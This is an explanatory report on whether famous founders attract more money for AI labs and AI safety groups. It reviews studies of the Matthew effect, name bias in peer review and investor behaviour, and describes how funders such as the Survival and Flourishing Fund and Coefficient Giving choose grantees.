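Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil have much the same idea as Discovery Loop. GV, which co-led Recursive's round, summarised the reasoning as "AI is code, and now AI can code", so AI should be able to improve itself. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in both Mirendil and Discovery Loop, describes Mirendil's plan as training models that are exceptionally good at AI research and using them to build better models.

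Investors appear to have paid for more than the approach the three labs share, because the labs' first rounds were very different sizes. Mirendil raised $200 million, Recursive raised $650 million and Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion. Discovery Loop's Dean is much better known than the founders of the other two labs.

The labs in this comparison have roughly the same approach, but Dean's team also has the longest record and perhaps the best contacts. The rounds also took place at different times, and a description of a few sentences can leave out important technical differences. At most, the comparison suggests that the people affected the size of the first round. Mirendil made up much of the difference five months later by raising another $1 billion.

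### What investors recover if the research fails

Investors may be paying partly for a team that a larger company would buy. Radical expects that most neolabs will never reach the frontier. In its middle scenario, between great success and collapse, a technology company or a frontier lab absorbs the staff and their ideas. Large companies have offered some AI experts roughly $300 million each. At that price, hiring four people like Discovery Loop's founders would cost $1.2 billion, the same as the lab's seed round.

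The coincidence is less reassuring to investors than it looks, because a salary goes to the employee and not to their last employer's shareholders. When Tulloch, Zoph and Metz left Thinking Machines, Meta and OpenAI gained experienced researchers without buying the company. Radical warns that even a deal for a whole team may be arranged so that little of the money reaches the lab's investors. It also thinks the number of likely buyers is shrinking, since most big cloud companies have already chosen partners.

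### A billion dollars without a famous founder

Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion, nearly as much as Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round, without anyone like Dean in charge. Ben Spector, the 25-year-old doctoral student who leads it, raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. In October, according to Ámbito, the company raised another $1 billion from investors led by Index Ventures and Lux Capital. If the $6 billion valuation for that round is right, the company's valuation quadrupled in nine months.

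The investors also saw advantages in people who weren't famous. At the time of the first round, the company's 11 employees included a 21-year-old co-founder and an 18-year-old high-school student. Spector had chosen not to pursue the best-known researchers. David Cahn of Sequoia Capital told Mint that he was interested in "today's 22-year-old" who would spend ten years pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

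The approach had obvious commercial value. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data and get more work out of each chip. Spector's brother Asher, another co-founder, argues that even a 10% improvement per chip could be worth a lot. He is probably right, since Anthropic would have saved nearly $900 million in the first half of 2026 if it had needed a tenth fewer chips and its costs had fallen in proportion.

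The company had famous supporters, Dean and Karpathy, who could give Spector some of the credibility he lacked. By October, the first round had also made the company well known. Most doctoral students who want to start an AI lab never raise anything close to $180 million, and newspapers rarely write about them. Flapping Airplanes shows that a founder can raise a lot of money without being famous, but we can't tell from one success how much fame would have helped.

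### Why Conjecture is not a fair comparison

Conjecture, a startup working on limited AI systems whose reasoning people can follow, has publicly described its approach, which it calls Cognitive Emulation. SSI has published almost nothing about its own approach, yet Conjecture has announced nothing close to SSI's $8 billion. One possible explanation is that investors prefer a famous name to a concrete safety plan.

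But the two companies offer investors different things. SSI promises a superintelligence, which could be worth trillions of dollars if SSI can build and sell it. Conjecture wants to limit what its systems can do, and customers may pay much less for a limited system, even if it is safer. Suppose an investor thinks SSI could one day be worth $1 trillion and Conjecture $10 billion. If both had the same chance of success and needed the same later investment, the investor should value SSI at 100 times as much as Conjecture, even if the same person ran both.

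Timing and track record differ too. Conjecture started in 2022, before ChatGPT, whereas Sutskever started SSI during an investment boom. He had also helped create several of the most important AI systems of the previous decade, which would have attracted investors even if few people outside the field had known his name. A fairer test would be to have Sutskever and Conjecture's founders pitch each other's plans to the same investors in the same week.

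## Does a well-known name by itself bring in more money?

A well-known name probably does bring in more money, but studies that try to isolate its effect have produced very different estimates, and nobody has run such a test on a billion-dollar funding round. In one experiment, reviewers were almost three times as likely to reject the same paper under a little-known author's name as under a Nobel laureate's. In a study of more than 100,000 grant applications, winning one grant raised a researcher's chance of winning a later one by only two or three percentage points.

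### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for equally good work. Researchers now use "Matthew effect" more broadly, for the tendency of recognition and resources to go to those who already have them, beyond what their work explains.

Merton's explanation is that scientists can't read everything, so they tend to choose by the author's reputation. According to *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists*, he argued that two publications of equal merit therefore get unequal recognition. The better-known author may then win more grants and attract better students, and may eventually do better work as a result.

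Much of Merton's evidence came from interviews with Nobel laureates, who were well placed to notice the effect but couldn't measure it. A laureate's latest grant might reflect ability, fame, or a well-equipped laboratory that earlier fame helped pay for. To separate these causes, researchers need cases where the work is equally good and only the recognition differs. Such cases are rare, so researchers have mostly had to create them or find settings where luck decided who was recognised.

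### Grants just above and below the line

Luck plays a large part in deciding which applicants near the cut-off win a grant. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch programme that ranks recent PhDs by their review scores and funds everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line have almost the same score, and a slightly more generous reviewer could have swapped them. If their careers then diverge, the likely cause is winning the grant rather than a difference in ability.

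Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. Excluding the original €250,000 grant, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research funding over eight years as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% compared with 19%).

Bol and colleagues checked whether differences in ability could explain the jump. Applicants one step apart elsewhere in the ranking did not differ in later success, so the jump came from crossing the funding line. After the grant, the winners also published no more papers and collected no more citations than their place in the ranking would predict, so later committees were not simply rewarding better results that the first grant had paid for.

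Part of the gap came from the losers themselves. Among the narrow winners, 59% applied for the mid-career grant, against 40% of the narrow losers. The losers weren't leaving academia or the country in greater numbers, so many of them had apparently just decided not to try again. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered:

- About 25% of the losers who applied were successful (10 ÷ 40). If 59% of losers had applied with the same success rate, 14.8% would have won, closing about 30% of the gap.
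- About 44% of the winners who applied were successful (26 ÷ 59). If only 40% of winners had applied, 17.6% would have won, closing about half of the gap.

An estimated 30% to 50% of the gap in later success came from differences in who applied. The estimate assumes the extra applicants would have done as well as the others, which is doubtful because people less likely to succeed may also be less likely to apply.

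Status could explain the rest, since a committee can see that an applicant has already won a prestigious grant. But a grant also gives a researcher more time, which may lead to a better proposal, and the Dutch data can't distinguish between these explanations.

A much larger replication found a smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) studied 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won funding later got later-career funding from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point overall difference therefore came from differences between the applicants. The remaining two or three points are uncertain, with about a 9% chance that winning early funding actually reduces the chance of later funding.

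Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate where the line fell and compare the five applicants nearest to it on each side. This makes luck a less convincing explanation of who won. They also used a statistical model that covers all applicants and infers their quality from citations and review scores. In the model, 36% of funded applicants of average quality had applied again after five years, against 29% of unfunded ones. Previous winners' applications got no better review scores and, if anything, slightly worse ones. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, the replication, is mainly evidence that losers give up, with little sign that reviewers favour winners, though one referee found its evidence for a Matthew effect "very strong and convincing".

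The results also vary by country and funder. At Luxembourg's research fund, 46% of narrow winners got later funding, compared with 14% of narrow losers. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 50% of narrow losers did, compared with 38% of narrow winners, though the difference could easily be chance. In the United States, *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that researchers who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) received $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years than narrow winners did. The difference disappeared in the following five years.

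British evidence is closer to the Dutch evidence. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of early-career medical grants later raised more research money. It found no other overall difference in academic output, although women who won gained in citations and influence.

Winning a grant therefore often makes the next one easier to get, but the large Dutch effect looks unusual. These studies also measure recognition well short of fame, such as a young biologist being known to a committee for winning a prestigious grant.

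### One paper, three bylines

A more direct way to test the effect of a name is to put different names on the same work. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with a finance paper by two of the study's own researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so the prestige of their employer couldn't affect the result.

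The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and got 534 reports. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The fairest comparison uses the 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author, because a name could not have influenced their decision to review the paper.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers recommending rejection | Recommending acceptance or minor changes |
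|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua, the early-career researcher | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Compared with anonymity, naming Smith lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and naming Inoua raised it by about 17. Being named apparently hurts an unknown author's chances, even when reviewers learn nothing bad from the name.

Reviewers could reasonably trust Smith more, because they can't check every step of a paper and a laureate with a long record may be less likely to have made a mistake. But Huber and colleagues also asked about things reviewers could see for themselves, such as whether the paper was well organised and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. A Nobel prize seems a poor reason to rate these more highly, yet Smith's name raised the ratings on all six questions. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which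 a good impression of one thing spreads to others.

The name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Among those who replied to the invitation, 38.5% agreed when the email named Smith and 30.7% when it named nobody. When it named Inoua, 28.5% agreed, which is too close to the anonymous figure to count as a difference. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name judged the paper less harshly. When the invitation named him too, his disadvantage compared with anonymity was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

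This is the strongest evidence that a name changes how experts judge identical work, but it comes from one paper and one laureate. The name was also especially likely to matter for this paper, because anonymous reviewers were almost evenly split on whether to reject it. It would have mattered less for a brilliant or terrible paper. Few people have a reputation like Smith's, so the average well-known researcher presumably gets a smaller advantage.

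### Hundreds of papers at a conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, tested a less extreme kind of fame on many more papers. While selecting papers for a computer science conference, they randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and assigned two reviewers from each group to each of 500 papers. One group could see the authors' names and employers, and the other couldn't. The researchers counted as famous any author who had published at least 100 papers and had at least three accepted at earlier editions of the conference. By this definition, 81 of the papers had a famous author.

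Among papers that the anonymous reviewers had rated equally, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) by 1.63. That would raise a 50% chance of a positive review to 62%, and a 25% chance to 35%. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.05 to 2.5.

The authors' employers mattered at least as much as their fame. A top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook) by 2.10. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they worked for Google. An investor who funds former Google or OpenAI staff may similarly be responding to the employer's name as well as the founder's.

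However, the anonymous scores used in this comparison were a poor measure of quality. Two anonymous reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. If famous authors write better papers on average, the anonymous scores will capture only part of the difference, and the calculation will credit some of the rest to fame. The real effect of fame could therefore be smaller than 1.63, or even absent. *The role of author identities in peer review* also notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the design and methods.

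Later studies mostly agree with the laureate experiment, though their results are less dramatic. *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* reports less bias when the British Ecological Society randomly hid authors' identities from reviewers. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a team led by Tim Pleskac of Indiana University compared reviews with and without authors' names for 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. Only 40% of the top-rated papers were the same under both systems, but the team attributed part of the difference to noise, since two groups of reviewers would pick somewhat different papers even if both saw the names.

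Some studies find that status has little effect, as in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, whose title gives its main finding. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped and made reviewers disagree more. The extra disagreement suggests that a name gives reviewers something to agree on. Likewise, ten investors who all admire the same founder may be relying on a single shared judgement, possibly about the founder's past.

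Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by following papers that scientists had published before they won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research funder. Winning couldn't have improved a paper that was already in print. Compared with similar papers by scientists who hadn't won, these papers gained citations after the appointment, but the gain was small and brief. It was larger when the paper's quality was harder to judge and when the scientist had been less eminent before. The winners were already highly regarded, so their colleagues perhaps learned little from one more honour.

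### What investors respond to

Few experiments have tested investors, who are harder to recruit than reviewers and have more to lose. In the best known, *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) worked with AngelList, a website that introduces startups to investors, to send some 4,500 investors about 17,000 emails on 21 startups. They randomly showed or hid certain facts in each email, including the founders' backgrounds, the company's progress with customers and who had already invested, and recorded who clicked to learn more.

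Information about an impressive team raised the number of clicks by about 13%. Information about the company's progress or its existing investors made no clear difference to the average investor. In a sense, investors put people first, even when choosing between ordinary startups with no newspaper coverage.

But the emails described founders' track records, meaning where they had studied and worked, and most of these founders weren't famous. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that choosing by team was a rational strategy, because a startup's people help to determine whether it succeeds. Their experiment therefore supports investing on the basis of a track record much more than investing on the basis of fame. An investor who clicks out of curiosity about a former Google engineer may also decline to fund the company after a meeting, and the experiment can't show how often that happens.

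Early success can also improve an investor's reputation. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) studied venture capital firms' first ten investments. Each additional one of these companies that went public predicted a rate of public listings up to 8% higher among the firm's later investments, though the effect faded with time.

Nanda and colleagues found that investment firms' early success came largely from investing in the right places and industries at the right time, and that firms which had done this once were not especially good at doing it again. Successful firms did move towards later funding rounds and deals with more investors, most likely because founders and other investors wanted to work with them and offered them better opportunities. A firm that was lucky at first could then earn good returns without much skill at picking companies.

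This evidence is weaker than an experiment because nobody assigned the early successes at random, so unmeasured skill could explain some of the later ones. If the explanation is right, an investor who backs a famous founder may gain access to the next promising lab even if the first one fails, because being known as one of the first lab's shareholders is valuable.

### What a famous donor adds

A well-known name can also lead people to give more to charity. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (Karlan and List, 2020) reports an experiment with TechnoServe, a charity that fights poverty by helping small businesses and farmers. The charity wrote to possible donors offering to match their gifts. Some letters said the matching money came from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, while others mentioned an unnamed donor. The letters that named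 the foundation raised more money, and the effect continued after the matching offer ended.

Since both groups of donors got the same offer, the Gates Foundation's name must have made the difference. But fame may not be the only reason. The foundation employs experts to examine charities before it supports them, and a donor who has no time to do this can reasonably rely on their work. An equally famous actor might have had less influence. Karlan and List also studied ordinary donors giving fairly small amounts, who know much less about a charity than a large foundation would.

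A respected funder's name may therefore be worth more to a safety group than the grant itself. Jaan Tallinn's matching pledge to Palisade Research could have this effect, but only on donors who know of Tallinn and trust his judgement about AI.

### Success that researchers handed out at random

Researchers can give people success without giving them a well-known name. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) did this on several websites in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*. On Kickstarter, where the public funds creative projects, they chose 200 new projects that had no funding yet and donated to 100 of them at random. According to *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success*, 70% of the projects they supported later attracted other donors, compared with 39% of the rest.

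Chance alone decided which projects got the money, so the two groups were of similar quality on average. With only 100 projects in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 44 percentage points, but even 18 points is considerable. The effect also didn't require a famous person, because visitors could see only that somebody had already given.

In a second study, the researchers varied the amount of initial help. Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success* reports that larger initial successes did not produce larger later ones. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that "it's the initial boost that matters", and that help had much more effect on people who started with very little. A new safety group's first outside grant might therefore do much more than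 its tenth to persuade other funders.

The same team got a much weaker result with political petitions. They added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions on Change.org. Those 100 went on to gain an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the other 100, a difference that chance could explain.

Two years later, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, tried again with 400 petitions of their own about economic inequality. They gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Petitions that started with more signatures attracted more new ones, but it took about 150 added signatures to bring in one extra. The average petition got only about four signatures from strangers, and one person signed 321 of the 400.

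The petition experiments tested only one way that success can lead to more success. The petitions stayed below the level at which Change.org would promote them on its front page, so strangers could see how many people had signed, but extra signatures didn't make them more likely to come across a petition. Publicity makes a famous founder's lab look popular and also helps it reach more people. The Kickstarter donations may have been more persuasive than signatures because donating costs money and signing doesn't. They also spared later donors the awkwardness of being the first to give, which was no longer an issue for a petition with five signatures.

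The 2014 experiments assigned early success at random, which isn't how a founder who built AlphaGo got theirs. As National Geographic noted in its report on the experiments, early advantages in the real world may go to people on merit, so that small differences in quality gradually grow. The experiments show that luck can start a run of success, but not how often it does.

### When a name is useful information

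A funder who pays more for a known name isn't necessarily biased, because the name can be evidence about the work. It should carry more weight when the funder has little other evidence.

Suppose that 30% of projects by founders with an excellent record succeed, and 10% of projects by unknown founders. An investor then learns something about a particular plan. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, says:

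odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the project were going to succeed than if it were going to fail. A promising presentation might have a strength of 2, and a working product with paying customers might have one of 50.

| What the investor has seen | Founder with an excellent record | Unknown founder |
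|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the name | 30% | 10% |
| A promising presentation (strength 2) | 46% | 18% |
| A working product (strength 50) | 96% | 85% |

A perfectly rational investor who has only a presentation to judge gives the known founder two and a half times the unknown founder's chance of success. Once there is a product to judge, the founder's record hardly changes the investor's estimate. A well-known name should therefore help most with fundraising at labs that have published nothing, including many neolabs. Azoulay and colleagues similarly found that an author's prestigious appointment helped papers most when the papers' quality was uncertain.

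Investors make a mistake when they give a founder's name more weight than the founder's record justifies. Knowing that Jeff Dean ran enormous computer systems at Google is relevant to judging a lab that needs such systems. Seeing his name in many headlines is much less informative, and an investor who relies on it may count the same information twice, once as his record and again as his fame. In the laureate experiment, some of the extra trust in Smith was probably reasonable, but the better marks for his tables probably weren't.

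No study here measures how much of investors' preference for famous AI founders is reasonable and how much is a mistake. Measuring that would require knowing how often famous and unknown founders with equally good records succeed, and most of the labs are too young to have succeeded or failed.

### Why none of this measures a billion-dollar round

None of these results can tell us how much a famous name adds to a lab's valuation. Reviewers spend a few hours on a paper and lose nothing if they are wrong. An investor with $500 million at stake can hire experts, question former colleagues and ask to see the research. Nvidia says it saw Safe Superintelligence's research. Such checks should reduce the influence of a name. But investors in some of these labs had only weeks to decide and very little to examine, which should increase it.

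A lab can also raise money when nine out of ten investors dislike it, because the tenth can fund it and set the price, whereas a conference will reject a paper that nine out of ten reviewers dislike. The reaction of an average reviewer or AngelList user is therefore weak evidence about the most enthusiastic investor, who may care about fame far more than most or not at all.

The biggest difficulty in measuring the effect of a name alone is that fame also changes what investors are buying. Changing the name on a paper leaves its content the same, but a famous founder makes hiring easier, so the lab may be worth more than one with an identical plan from someone unknown. An experiment that swapped the names on two labs' plans would therefore change the labs' prospects as well as their reputations.

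A single experiment also won't capture how small advantages can build up. *The present and future of peer review* points out that small biases can add up to large disparities when a person faces many decisions. If a known name made success 1.2 times as likely at each of five steps, such as getting a meeting, hiring a team and raising each later round, it would make success at all five about 2.5 times as likely (1.2⁵).

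Even so, the studies give a rough idea of how much fame could matter. In the experiment with the largest ratio, the share of reviewers who wanted to accept the paper with few or no changes was about six times as high for the laureate as for the novice. If fame had also multiplied all private investment in American AI companies by six in 2025, which is a very generous assumption, then without it investors would still have spent about 86 times as much as philanthropists gave to AI safety, instead of 515 times. Most of that investment went to companies with far better reasons to attract money than a famous founder, such as revenue.

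A factor of six would matter much more when comparing one lab with another. The better-known Discovery Loop team's first round was exactly six times the size of Mirendil's. The match is a coincidence and doesn't prove that fame caused the difference, but an effect of that size is within the range that experiments have found.

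## How do AI safety funders choose whom to support?

AI safety funders leave most decisions to a small number of trusted people, who rarely have time to examine every applicant properly. A known name therefore helps in AI safety too. But the largest grants have gone to people whom safety researchers respect and who are mostly unknown to the public. Funders publish very little about the applicants they reject, so it is hard to tell how often they overlook good ones.

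### One enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, doesn't hold a vote on each applicant. It asks a panel of evaluators, called recommenders, how much good another dollar would do at each organisation, and software turns their answers into grants. A round takes six to eight months and works roughly like this:

1. An organisation fills in an application form. The form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from a trusted person who has a budget to award.
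2. A Speculation Grant guarantees the organisation a place in the main round.
3. Each recommender skims every eligible application and looks into some of them more closely.
4. For each organisation, the recommender draws a curve that shows how the value of a further dollar falls as the organisation gets more money. In 2021 this took three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
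5. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and adjust their curves.
6. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, according to how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money.
7. The software spends each recommender's share a little at a time, always where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
8. Tallinn makes any final adjustments.

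Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to direct and rates the first dollar at 10 for group A and 5 for group B. Each group could use $1 million, and the value falls in a straight line:

value of next dollar = value of first dollar × (1 − money already given ÷ $1 million)

Group A gets the first $500,000 because, until then, its next dollar is worth more than 5. The software then splits the remaining $300,000 so that the next dollar stays equally valuable at both groups. A ends up with $600,000 and B with $200,000, and another dollar would be worth 4 at either group.

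Since the software follows each recommender's own curves, the others can't outvote a recommender who strongly favours an organisation. In 2025, SFF recommended $1,014,000 for Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. All but $12,000 came from the three recommenders of one track.

A group that every recommender likes but none ranks first can lose out under this method. SFF therefore adds an artificial recommender whose curves are the average of the other recommenders'. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, the group that tested Gemini for manipulation.

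Tallinn's own choices matter a great deal. For 2025, SFF expected a budget of $2 million to $4 million each for the Fairness Track and the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power. The three Freedom recommenders directed $14 million, while the three Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. Tallinn also gives SFF his priorities and helps choose the recommenders.

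The curves can also show where further money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation with an extra $15 million. The largest addition, $1.21 million, goes to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

Being well known can help an applicant well before the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs its software. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the speculators, who award Speculation Grants and largely decide which applications recommenders evaluate. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. That isn't an acceptance rate, because it leaves out applications that were never evaluated. A recommender can add an application without a Speculation Grant, but rarely does.

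Recommenders have very little time for each applicant. Spending one working day on each of the nearly 90 projects that SFF listed for funding in 2025 would take about four months, not counting projects that got nothing. Mowshowitz couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, and wrote that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". One easy heuristic, or rule of thumb, is whether anyone trustworthy has heard of the applicant.

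About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, and the software favoured groups that agreed to accept them. A group that knows other wealthy donors can collect these pledges more easily, so contacts can help again at the end of the process.

### Coefficient Giving's staff and Project Tailwind

At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, employees choose the grants. One grantmaker investigates an organisation and recommends a sum, and usually only one other person has to approve it, according to Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient has shortened its investigations because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and it says staff time is now the main limit on its impact.

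In 2026 it told applicants for grantmaking jobs that they would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, or nearly $16,000 for each of about 1,900 working hours. In 2016, Daniel Dewey alone spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research before a grant of $500,000, or $5,000 for each hour of his time. A few very large grants could account for much of the change, so the time spent on each applicant may not have fallen by as much. But a grantmaker working at the new pace has to decide fairly quickly whom to trust.

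Coefficient has three main ways of finding organisations to support. One is to renew grants to groups it already knows, which favours those with a track record. Some renewals are large, such as the $68 million over three years it recommended for Epoch AI and the more than $70 million over two years it recommended for Redwood Research.

Coefficient Giving also runs open calls. Its *Request for Proposals* invited people and organisations worldwide to describe AI governance projects by January 2026, and its *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* offers funding for projects that help society prepare for that risk. Calls like the *Request for Proposals* ask for a short expression of interest before a full proposal, so applicants the funder doesn't know can try without spending weeks on paperwork. Their record and references can still influence the outcome.

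Coefficient increasingly decides that an organisation ought to exist and then looks for someone to start it. Staff closed one of their open calls partly to make time for this. Finding founders this way takes much more work per dollar than reading applications, and it depends heavily on reputation, since grantmakers can hardly approach someone they haven't heard of.

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to try to widen the search for founders. It offers up to $2 million for an idea and $20 million for an organisation, though it reserves its largest grants for teams with a strong track record. Coefficient describes finding founders through a public call, a network of talent scouts, direct outreach, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

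The bounty pays people for using contacts they already have. It could bring in founders whom Coefficient's staff would not otherwise meet, particularly if the scouts work outside the usual universities and AI companies. If most scouts come from the same circles as the staff, they will probably suggest the sort of people the staff already know.

### Giving individuals a budget

Regranting means giving a trusted individual a budget and letting them choose who gets the money, as SFF does with its speculators. They had already handed out about $6.2 million of the sum SFF recommended in 2025. Most organisations receive a Speculation Grant within a month of its approval, while those waiting for the main round may run out of money first.

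Manifund, a website where anyone can see the proposals and grants, works similarly. In 2025 it made 234 grants, sometimes within days, worth about $6 million in total, or roughly $26,000 each on average.

Regranting relies on familiarity by design. Mowshowitz recommends giving where a donor has "local knowledge", meaning information about people or projects that larger funders lack. If a project looks excellent to everyone but still has no money, other funders may have found a problem with it. A donor who knows that the others haven't heard of the project has less reason to worry. The disadvantage is that this approach doesn't help people whom no regrantor knows.

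Public reviews could reduce that disadvantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* announced a $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects that need money, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for reducing existential risk from AI. Anyone can post an evaluation of a project there, so a stranger might favourably review an unknown applicant's work. But known applicants may attract more reviews, and their friends can write some of them.

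### Two famous scientists start nonprofits

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025. It aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain its reasoning without pursuing goals of its own. Waters (2025) reported in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

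LawZero is not among the recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published for 2025, so Tallinn's support probably reached it another way. Famous founders may not have to apply at all, because SFF's Initiative Committee makes grants without receiving applications, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Nothing public connects the committee to LawZero, though.

Bengio then attracted backers beyond the usual AI safety funders. By late August LawZero had raised more than $35 million and won a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In February 2026 Canada's AI minister said that LawZero was seeking money to grow to over 200 staff and that the federal government had signed a letter of intent to support it. Such a letter is closer to a pledge than to a grant. The minister promised to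 be a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*).

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman moved even faster. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026. About a week later, BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. By 8 September he was scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which had an initial $10 million from Coefficient. The institute aims to measure the risks of AI with mathematical precision. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from the people building the most advanced models.

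Coefficient Giving approved the money 12 days after its first conversation about the institute. The grant was 20 times the size of its first grant to MIRI, which followed a long review of MIRI's research. Coefficient's larger budget and greater hurry in 2026 explain some of the difference, but 12 days is too short to learn much about how someone so new to AI safety will perform in the field.

| Organisation | Started | Money reported | How long it took |
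|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | 2025 | Nearly $30 million from several donors | In place at launch |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | 2026 | $10 million from Coefficient | In place at launch |
| Resolution | 2026 | $160 million from Coefficient | A couple of months |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | More than $30 million in one year, from several funders | About three years |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Less than $34 million in total from Coefficient | First four years |

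LawZero and FAR.AI are the most closely matched pair. Each had about 15 researchers and roughly $30 million in new funding commitments in 2025, but FAR.AI had first spent about three years building a track record. The name and scientific record of LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, seem to have let it skip that stage. MIRI took in $1.6 million in 2015, when it was about 15 years old, although far less money was available for AI safety then.

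Resolution raised more than five times as much as LawZero had at launch, though its founder, Geoffrey Irving, isn't famous among the general public. Safety researchers knew his work well because he had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient calls the $160 million its largest AI safety grant. Coefficient was apparently paying for a track record and an ambitious plan, and Irving's standing among specialists would have helped it trust both.

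Tsimerman's fame may also have been a reasonable thing to pay for. His institute needs to persuade mathematicians to leave their usual research for a few months, and a Fields medallist can probably do that better than an unknown researcher with more experience of AI safety. The visitors may or may not produce useful safety research.

Bengio's fundraising also shows how little fame helps a founder raise money without shares to sell. Fortune (2025) reports that he wanted LawZero to work free of commercial pressures. LeCun, who won the same prize and is comparably famous, raised $1.03 billion for his company AMI Labs, about 30 times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. The two organisations have different plans and started in different years, but LawZero's plan to expand to 200 staff suggests that Bengio could have used much more money.

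### The case against insiders

After helping SFF choose grantees for the first time in 2021, Mowshowitz complained that reputations and relationships within effective altruism had strongly influenced the results, although SFF has no formal tie to the movement. Most of the round's $9.6 million went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism in their applications.

His advice to applicants who only wanted money was to associate with insiders, ask for a lot and tell a familiar story about how the work would help. Recommenders could quickly trust someone they or a friend knew, but they didn't have the hours needed to check on a stranger. He thought some six- and seven-figure grants had received remarkably little investigation.

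A funder can count the ten papers a policy group promised and delivered, but a theorist with a strange new idea may have nothing to show for three years. Mowshowitz has argued that people who must keep justifying their work become less productive, and that this does "huge damage" to academic science. He would rather funders gave unconditional grants to people who have already done good work. He discloses that anonymous benefactors support his own writing this way, so he has seen the benefits but is not a neutral judge.

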